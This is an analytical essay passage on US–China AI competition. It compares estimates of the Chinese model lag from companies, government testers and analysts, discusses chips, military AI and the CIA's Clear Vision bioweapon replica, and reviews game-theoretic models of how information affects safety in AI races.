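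Other leaders of American laboratories were also measured. Altman called R1 impressive for its price and promised better models, but conceded that OpenAI's lead would be smaller than in previous years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought R1 was probably the best work he had seen from China, but saw no new scientific advance in it and thought people were exaggerating its importance. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied American laboratories with training data, put R1 roughly level with the best American models. He had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after the inauguration, urging Trump to win "the AI War".

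Later evidence mostly supported Amodei on cost. DeepSeek reported in Nature that September that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of the cost of V3 itself. The low training figures were therefore credible, but they covered only particular runs. Investors had been wrong to expect weaker demand for chips. Demand kept growing, and Nvidia's shares passed their old peak that summer.

Amodei's estimate of the lag also held up. In 2026, US government testers found that the best American models tended to be about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. But R1 came only four months after o1, so his figure described V3 better than it described R1, the newer kind of model that had caused the shock.

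The first government test results that included R1 came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks in programming and cyber operations than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

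The comparison included GPT-5, released more than six months after R1, so it can't show how far behind R1 was at release. The same report found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick could read the report as proof of American dominance, but a company selling American models might have worried more about the downloads than the test scores.

The week after R1's release is the best comparison of builders and outsiders in the record, because both groups were judging the same model from the same published paper. The builders understood that the price of one training run is only part of the cost of a research programme, but careful outsiders could have learned this from the paper too. Building AI did not make Amodei relaxed about China. He thought R1 made American restrictions on chip exports even more important, and he warned that without them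 China might match the United States once AI became powerful enough to transform its military strength.

### Five estimates of one model's lag

The capability lag is the time by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, and several very different estimates of its lag appeared within weeks.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
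|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen by DeepSeek | V4 and American models on DeepSeek's published results | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | V4 and the best American models, in DeepSeek's judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | V4 and American models on narrow cyber tasks | About 5 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models generally | About 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 and American models on nine sets of tests | About 8 months |

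DeepSeek said V4 was further behind than its chosen tests suggested. The Cipher Brief reports that the company acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released the model. CAISI (2026) calculated that the results in DeepSeek's own technical report would put V4 level with American models only two months old.

CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which statisticians estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the models are the students. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty:

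*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI measures ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI converted this gap into months by finding when the best American model had been about as good as V4. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

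The size of the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 depends on which tests are included. On three sets of mathematics problems, V4 solved 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 solved between 96 and 100 percent. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 solved about 32 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, which involves rewriting a tool in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Unpublished tests tend to show a wider gap, partly because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

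CAISI works for a government that wants to demonstrate American leadership, but it took some care to be fair. It chose its tests before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported V4 to be cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where it could compare costs, the opposite of its 2025 finding.

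Measuring the gap in months can mislead. If American progress doubled in speed, a Chinese laboratory that stayed eight months behind would trail by twice as many points. All these comparisons also use only released models. American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so their staff know something about the true gap that no outside tester does, but even the staff don't know what Chinese laboratories are holding back.

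### Kimi K3 and the GLM models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Arena, which ran the tests, ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In Arena's text ranking, K3 placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, and K3 cost 40 percent less. According to the article, American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

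A week later the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, a model tries to build working attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 built one in none of 41 cases, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

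In another test, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was still dangerous even though it trailed the American models.

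These results are compatible with Arena's, because people choosing between two web pages judge how good they look and whether they work, while a network attack requires a model to get many steps right in a row. A model can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. The official testers also estimated K3's overall cyber ability from only one set of 41 tasks. They tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would have found the gap smaller.

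The British institute had already found that the lag had shortened, according to figures in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder. Through most of 2025, open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released six to ten months earlier. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, the lag was four to seven months. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like an Anthropic model released 4.3 months before it, though the gap was a little longer for multi-step attacks. The Decoder judged that K3's results fitted the same pattern.

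A few weeks after K3's release, the heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own estimates on a Stanford University podcast. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months and Sasha Baker of OpenAI at about six. Both had come from government, so they were relaying their companies' views more than drawing on their own experience of training models. Both estimates are consistent with the results of the official tests.

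Chhabra also claimed that the lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies weren't distilling American models, which means training their own models on answers collected from American ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. American companies are better placed than outsiders to know that distillation happens, because they can see suspicious requests on their own systems. But nobody can test how good Chinese models would have been without it. Baker was more cautious and said that China's many talented researchers would have produced very capable models anyway.

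### Chips tell a different story

The American lead looks far larger when measured by computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared two of the biggest data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

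The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI projects that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. AI chips need this fast memory, and its supply limits how many Huawei can make. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 200 to one. For 2028, Epoch projects 11 times the memory and nine times the computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 to one. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the American export controls, estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output.

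Chinese AI lags by months, not the years one would expect from the country's chip production alone. One reason is that China can still use foreign chips. Colin Kahl, who hosted the Stanford podcast, mentioned reports of smuggled Nvidia chips and of Chinese companies renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese engineers have found efficient methods, and distillation probably helps. Companies also need only some of their chips to train models. They use the rest to serve customers, and shortages show up there first. According to Chhabra, both Z.ai and Moonshot had trouble meeting demand for their 2026 models.

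Computing power is also harder to measure than it looks. Analysts often express a country's supply in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that counting operations per second misses other differences between chips, and criticizes the US government for not collecting the information needed to know how China uses its chips. Epoch AI found that the specifications of Chinese chips are catching up with those of Western ones, but that developers still prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Someone who has trained a model on a Huawei chip would know this firsthand, but outsiders can also learn it from Chinese developers' public complaints.

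A transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that leaked in 2026 included a comparison of Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham checked this comparison and related Chinese claims against technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. One was the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Outsiders can't inspect the hardware that trained a model, even when they can download the model, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, much as American analysts once did with Soviet factories.

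Adoption can be measured in two ways, neither of which depends much on having the best model, and they give different answers about China. Ding argued in 2023 that analysts should judge China by how well it spreads technology through its economy, and told the Senate that year, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, that by this standard China was far from being a science and technology superpower. But if adoption means how many people around the world use Chinese models, the growth in downloads after R1 suggests that China has done very well.

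### How Chinese builders see the American lead

Chinese developers have mostly described themselves as behind. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real difference was between original work and imitation. He said that DeepSeek's problem was American bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

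At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories in the next three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) contrasted this caution with the general impression that China was about to catch up.

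Over the following months, the lag shrank in the British tests, and Tang's own company produced the model that came closest in narrow cyber tests. Tang may have meant the gap in computing power or the gap with unreleased American models, and he could have been right about either. But the Chinese builders had overestimated the American lead in released models, as the researchers whom Toner, Xiao and Ding consulted in 2023 apparently had.

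Chinese developers had practical reasons to be modest. A Chinese company that boasts about matching American models invites tighter export controls, and one that complains about chips may get help from Beijing. But the developers may also have overrated their American rivals, as the Manhattan Project's scientists overrated Germany. DeepSeek's claim that V4 was three to six months behind is an exception, since the tests suggest the gap was somewhat longer.

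### Military AI, where nobody can run the test

A state can download the Chinese model Kimi K3 but not the software that guides Chinese drones. AI is also harder to observe once deployed than a missile, because a satellite can photograph a drone but can't show how well its software recognises a target. Judgements about the Chinese army's AI therefore rest on Chinese writings, the army's purchases, and comparisons with other armed forces.

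*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the first kind of evidence. Sam Bresnick told Lawfare that he had kept hearing poorly supported claims in Washington that China was catching up with the United States in military AI, or even pulling ahead, and that it cared less about the risks. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty were by people at the army's institutions and 16 by people in the defence industry.

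Many of these authors thought China was behind the United States. They worried about protecting networks from attack, keeping communications open in a major war and making AI that soldiers could trust, and Bresnick noted that the American military seems to have similar problems. They also described problems that may be more specific to China, including poor collection and management of military data, a lack of advanced sensors and weak testing standards. Several feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war by accident.

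These Chinese articles support Shanahan's view that the two armies face similar difficulties. But they have limits, as Bresnick explains. Even authors in the army may not know about its most secret systems, or may not be allowed to write about them. Chinese censors may have removed some criticism. The articles also predate ChatGPT's effect on military planning. Other research by the same centre found that the Chinese army was already buying AI for analysing intelligence, recognising targets and managing supplies.

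Chinese writers on military AI appear to watch the United States much as Americans watch China. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes an author at a state-owned electronics company who cited American research plans as proof that China "urgently needs to catch up".

The lag in Chinese models probably matters less for military AI than anywhere else. The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that a lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" to an army, because bringing a new system into service takes years. If so, testing Chinese chatbots reveals very little about the Chinese army, and people who build chatbots have no great advantage in judging it. Officers who have tried to get AI into service, such as Shanahan and Chaillan, have more relevant experience, but those two disagreed. Bresnick, who has no such experience, found the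 best evidence by reading Chinese-language sources.

### What the companies wanted

American AI companies have cited the threat from China when asking for many different things. After the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts in the same period. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests set up a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules. These examples come from an article in Transformer, which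 discloses that its publisher's main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Those judging Chinese AI have differing interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls the export controls misguided. Anthropic, whose competitors include Chinese laboratories, wants stricter ones. Chhabra worked on technology competition with China in Biden's White House, which imposed the controls, and now argues that without them China might be in the lead. Ding's newsletter criticized Anthropic under the title *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

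The companies' estimates of the lag have nevertheless been close to the results of official tests. A company that claimed in 2026 that China was two years behind, or already ahead, would soon look foolish, because thousands of people could compare the models. The officials Altman spoke to in 2017 had no models to compare. The companies' interests now show more clearly in claims outsiders can't check, such as what China intends, what its models would be like without distillation, and what would have happened without export controls.

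### How the judgements scored

The table leaves out claims that nobody can yet check, including most of those about military AI.

| Date | Judge | Experience | Judgement | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman | Helped to lead an AI laboratory | China had a crash programme for AGI | Overestimate |
| 2021 | Chaillan | Managed Pentagon software | China already led in AI | Overestimate |
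| 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Research on China and AI policy | China was at least two or three years behind | Underestimate |
| January 2025 | Investors | None | DeepSeek had made AI far cheaper, so demand for chips would fall | Wrong about chips |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Led an AI laboratory | V3 was seven to ten months behind and its cost was on trend | Close |
| January 2026 | Tang | Founded a Chinese AI laboratory | The American lead might be growing | Overestimate of the American lead in released models |
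| April 2026 | DeepSeek | Built the model | V4 was three to six months behind | Slightly too favourable to itself |
| Mid-2026 | Chhabra and Baker | Policy staff at AI laboratories | China was about six to nine months behind | Close |

Builders judged the cost and quality of models they could examine better than outsiders did, but they were no better at judging what China had decided to do. Among the Americans, Altman and Chaillan, who both had some practical experience, overestimated China the most, while outsiders who studied China closely tended to underestimate it. Chinese builders mostly overestimated their rival.

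These are only eight judgements, and four of them came from people who had led work on the most advanced models. The accurate ones also came late, after Chinese companies had started to publish models that anyone could test, so better evidence may explain much of the builders' success.

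## What follows for an AI race

By 2026 anyone could download a leading Chinese model and test it, and most informed estimates of how far such models trailed American ones agreed to within a few months. The remaining practical questions are whether a government should build advanced AI itself to judge its rivals better, and whether better judgement would make anyone slow down.

### How company knowledge reaches governments

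Companies employ most of the people who have trained frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. A government can try to learn what these people know without building anything itself.

The simplest way for a government to draw on AI engineers' knowledge is to hire them, but that knowledge goes out of date. The CIA's lead analyst on Iraq's aluminium tubes had worked on American centrifuges, but their design was very different and the programme had ended 16 years before he presented his case. AI changes much faster. An engineer who left a laboratory at the start of 2024 would have missed reasoning models such as o1, which arrived that September. People also move from government to AI companies, as Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker did, and then speak about China's progress for employers with a stake in how it is judged.

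A government can also make companies report on the AI they build. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required them to notify the government when they planned to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing, and to share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. But the order did not require any particular test, and President Trump cancelled it in January 2025.

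The United States and Britain have also set up testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute. They don't train frontier models, but their staff write tests for them and see where the models fail. Their estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 were close to those of the American companies, so people can evidently learn to judge a model well without building one like it.

Testing bodies mostly see models that companies have released or are about to release. Outside evaluators placed inside a company can see more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The companies can remove some confidential information from the evaluators' reports. These evaluators could tell a government how far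 American laboratories' internal models are ahead of their public ones. But their job is to check the companies' safety, and they cannot see what Chinese laboratories have not released.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much bigger step, a US government takeover of AGI development in a single project. She takes no position on whether this should happen. Her plan includes an intelligence division to track China's progress by monitoring how much electricity its data centres use, following chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. She wants this division kept strictly apart from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. Her main example is the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later blamed their lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

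Keeping the analysts apart from the builders would protect their assessments from the builders' interests, but it could also make it harder for them to learn what the builders know. During the missile gap, CIA analysts learned from American contractors what a large Soviet deployment would look like. When the CIA assessed Iraq's aluminium tubes, it did not ask rocket engineers until weeks before the war.

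Hastings-Woodhouse addresses a similar problem in discussing who should assess the project's own risks. She cites a 1983 National Research Council report that recommended a clear line between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it, but not separate staffs, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. She would separate the staffs anyway and have them meet often. The same arrangement would suit the intelligence division. Its analysts should be able to question the builders freely, but the analysts' budgets and promotions shouldn't depend on the builders.

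Even in a plan for a giant government AI project, the division would learn about China by observing it, and none of the division's proposed sources of information requires a frontier model.

### Building a weapon to understand it: Clear Vision

The United States has sometimes built part of a weapon mainly to judge a threat from others. It gave up biological weapons in 1969 and then helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them. In the 1990s it learned that the Soviet Union and Iraq had cheated. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the New York Times article that made the American projects public, reported that Washington spent billions of dollars a year assessing foreign tanks, bombs and jets but knew relatively little about the workings of weapons it had long ago given up.

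In 1997 the CIA began a project called Clear Vision. It feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale, and it had reports that at least one country was trying to buy it. After its spies failed to find or buy one, the agency had a replica made, without a fuse and other essential parts, and tested it with a harmless substitute for germs. At about the same time, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials, and it also produced only harmless substitutes. The Pentagon wanted to know how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same and, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, whether such a small plant would leave signs that could give it away.

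A third project was still a plan in 2001. Russian scientists had described a modified strain of anthrax, and the Pentagon wanted to reproduce it to check that the vaccine it gave American soldiers still worked. The United States had first asked Russia for a sample and never received one. So in two of the three cases the Americans wanted the foreign original, and decided to make a copy only because they couldn't get it.

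Officials disagreed about whether Clear Vision was legal. The treaty lets countries keep germs for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the project was defensive and therefore allowed. A State Department official argued that the treaty forbade even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for making it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the treaty, thought the secret research "foolish, but not illegal" and said that such work should be done openly. The argument was still unsettled when the CIA ended Clear Vision in 2000.

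Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that other governments can find out what a country is making more easily than why. They may therefore treat a defensive copy as preparation for an attack and start similar work of their own, which may later turn offensive. The United States made this more likely by leaving the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the treaty exchange. Tucker thinks that if Iran had done the same work in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* goes further and concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against them.

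The reaction in 2001 was much quieter than one would expect from these arguments. Brugger found that European governments said almost nothing in public, although one official worried that other countries could now more easily pass off their own work as defence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure, and *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg 2003) reports that sympathy for the United States kept its allies from showing their anger. No government is known to have started a weapons programme because of Clear Vision.

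The secrecy may have done more definite harm. In the summer of 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have opened biological research sites to international inspection. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that few countries had expected it to reject both the draft and the negotiations. Administration officials told the New York Times that the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied this and said that the agreement would have made it very hard to work on defences. If the officials were right, the United States gave up a chance to inspect its rivals' laboratories partly to protect projects meant to help it understand their weapons.

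The public record doesn't clearly show that the projects improved any estimate. Rosenberg doubted that Clear Vision could help, since anyone preparing for a germ attack ought to assume the worst anyway. The Nevada plant did show that a small germ factory was feasible, but such proof can also make a false report more believable. The Pentagon had this fresh proof while it was circulating Curveball's invented story about Iraqi mobile germ factories. Nothing shows that the proof influenced the Pentagon's handling of the story, but nobody could have learned from the plant whether Curveball was lying.

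No treaty forbids a government to train a frontier model, but in another way the precedent is worse for AI. The CIA could leave out the fuse and argue that its replica was not a bomb, but a government that trains a frontier model to find out how hard it is ends up with one. A rival would have no reason to treat that model differently from any other. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the engineer Eric Drexler's blog, warns that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

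### Cheaper ways to learn about a rival

Running a rival's open-weight models is the most direct substitute for building one's own, and governments already do it. It requires engineers who can run the models properly and write new test questions, but it is far cheaper than training a competing model. It gives no information about unreleased models or military systems, and it would end if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

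Meetings between experts could reveal some things that testing can't. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complicated the technology was, the more closely the two sides' engineers had to work together and the more each side risked giving away, so these exchanges needed a high degree of trust. This complicates Jack Shanahan's proposal to bring officials with hands-on experience into talks with China, because the people who would learn the most also have the most secrets to reveal. Visits can also fail to correct a mistaken belief. Edward Feigenbaum's visit to Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, did little to ease his alarm about it.

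Agreed verification requires less trust, because each side can check a specific fact. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held a Joint Verification Experiment to develop and test ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions by their seismic waves. They needed these measurements to check compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the two countries were still competing in nuclear weapons at the time.

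AI is harder to verify than uranium enrichment. An inspector at a uranium plant can measure the level of enrichment, but an inspector at a data centre will find no physical trace that distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. One proposal is to build the checks into the chips. RAND researchers judged this possible but thought it might take several years, while the designers of one scheme thought they could have convincing prototypes after about 18 months of concerted work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests placing this research outside any central AGI project, so that security could be looser and foreign scientists could take part.

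Verification depends on builders, but more on people who design chips than on people who train models. Testing and exchanges also need builders to write the tests and understand the answers. A country with no AI engineers would therefore have good reason to develop more than a little expertise, because in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people who knew a little about AI trusted it too readily. That is a reason to employ engineers and buy enough computing power to run other people's models, but a weak reason to train a frontier model. It is weaker still for the United States, where several companies already train such models and one more would add almost nothing to what Washington knows about China.

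### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The other hope is that governments with accurate estimates of their rivals would hurry less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which accurate estimates can make them hurry more.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, which here means its skill at building AI. Each also chooses a level of *safety* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so:

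score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.75 therefore runs a 25 percent risk of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

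Armstrong and colleagues worked out the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They considered teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 both take complete precautions if neither knows either team's capability. A team that cut its safety slightly would gain exactly as much from a higher chance of winning as it would lose from disasters in races it would have won anyway.

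If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half its capability. A strong team expects to win without taking risks, while a weak team takes them to have a chance of winning.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines the risk. With an enmity of 1, the weaker team gets nothing from the stronger team's success, so it would drop every precaution if that let it win. To be sure of winning, the stronger team must lower its own safety level to the size of the gap. If the gap is 1 or more, the stronger team can take complete precautions and still be sure of winning.

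| Capabilities of the two teams | Gap | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0.1 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 25% | 40% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 1.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | | 33% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability removes the danger when the teams are far apart in capability and greatly increases it when they are close. In this example, the increase is larger on average than the reduction.

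When the teams dislike each other less, however, knowing both capabilities can reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, it lowers the average risk from 56 to 42 percent. A team that gets half the benefit of its rival's success has more to lose by taking risks.

A state also learns about its own capability by building AI. In the first example, going from knowing nothing to knowing one's own capability is enough to raise the average risk from zero to 33 percent. A team that finds out it is weak starts taking risks, and its rival has to allow for that. A government with working laboratories can't realistically remain completely ignorant of its own ability, although Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to such ignorance, since nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to make.

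### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, which makes even a tiny advantage worth a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

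A team that leads by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 6. When *m* is small, cutting precautions raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, so teams mostly don't do it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races were usually more dangerous. When competitors knew each other's capabilities, a race was safer if decisiveness was low and more dangerous if it was high. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the effect reversed at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6. As in the earlier model, learning only one's own capability never made a race safer.

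Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the final steps are clear. They therefore recommend openness about capabilities in the early stages and see more danger in it later. Decisiveness followed this pattern in fission research. In 1939 physicists in several countries were still publishing their results, and estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need varied enormously. By 1942 the Americans and British knew much better what a bomb would take, and they were spending heavily and keeping their work secret.

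It is hard to tell which stage AI has reached. In 2023 they treated talk of imminent human-level AI as hype and warned governments against acting on it, but progress since then has been much faster than they expected. They also suggest that people who expect rapid progress probably believe that decisiveness is high, which would now include the staff of the leading laboratories. But companies have repeatedly overtaken one another without any of them winning for good, which looks more like a race with low decisiveness. The advice to be open or secretive depends on how high decisiveness is, and nobody has measured it.

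### Correcting an overestimate and confirming a close race

The teams in these models either know the truth or know that they don't, so none of them is mistaken. But the same rules show what would happen if a team were wrong.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the other team has 0.3, with an enmity of 1. A leader that knows this takes complete precautions. If it wrongly believes that its rival has 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, even though it would have won with complete precautions. Correcting that overestimate would remove the whole risk. But if the rival really has 1.4, learning this gives the leader a reason to cut its safety to 0.1.

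*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people do react this way. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. They were playing a game with no real disaster at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a government.

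A larger gap between rivals doesn't always make a race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind isn't very capable, that state waits to deploy unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising the result, write that a large gap raises the risk among bitter enemies. A state far behind an enemy it greatly fears may feel it has little to lose.

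The historical evidence is mixed on whether correcting people's mistakes about a rival calms them. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." But Timothy McDonnell found that the Manhattan Project did not slow down when its own intelligence teams reported that Germany was far behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American missile build-up on the belief that the Soviets were ahead, and they think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Their own figures make this doubtful. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had about 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Some of that growth probably came from programmes already under way, but the build-up continued after the United States knew it was ahead.

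### What an underestimate costs

An underestimate can make the race safer. Suppose again that the leader has 1.5 and its rival 1.4, but the leader thinks the rival has only 0.3. The leader takes complete precautions, which gives it a score of 0.5. If the rival knows this, it can win with a safety level just under 0.9. The risk of disaster is then about 10 percent, compared with 90 percent if both had known the truth. But the leader has lost, and with an enmity of 1 it minds that as much as a disaster.

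No government would knowingly choose to be the leader in that example, and none can sensibly adopt ignorance as a policy, so there is a strong case against wanting calmer estimates. A state that thinks its rival is years behind may neglect the security of its laboratories, put off preparing for the rival's success and then panic when it learns the truth.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because he underestimated the Soviets. After the launch he sped it up, and the United States put up its first satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Sputnik surprised the White House and the public more than the CIA's analysts, who had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time, but their forecast did not prevent the rush.

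Underestimating a rival can also prevent agreements, because a leader who thinks the lead will last has little reason to bargain over it. Leslie Groves's belief that a Soviet bomb was decades away, for instance, supported the case for keeping the American monopoly.

A bargain may also depend on states judging the gap in their capabilities roughly right. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only at some sizes of gap. Governments that misjudge the gap could reject a pact that would have worked, or rely on one that won't.

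### When seeing the other side makes restraint possible

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses its level of safety only once. Real competitors can watch each other and react, so they can use information in a way these models leave out.

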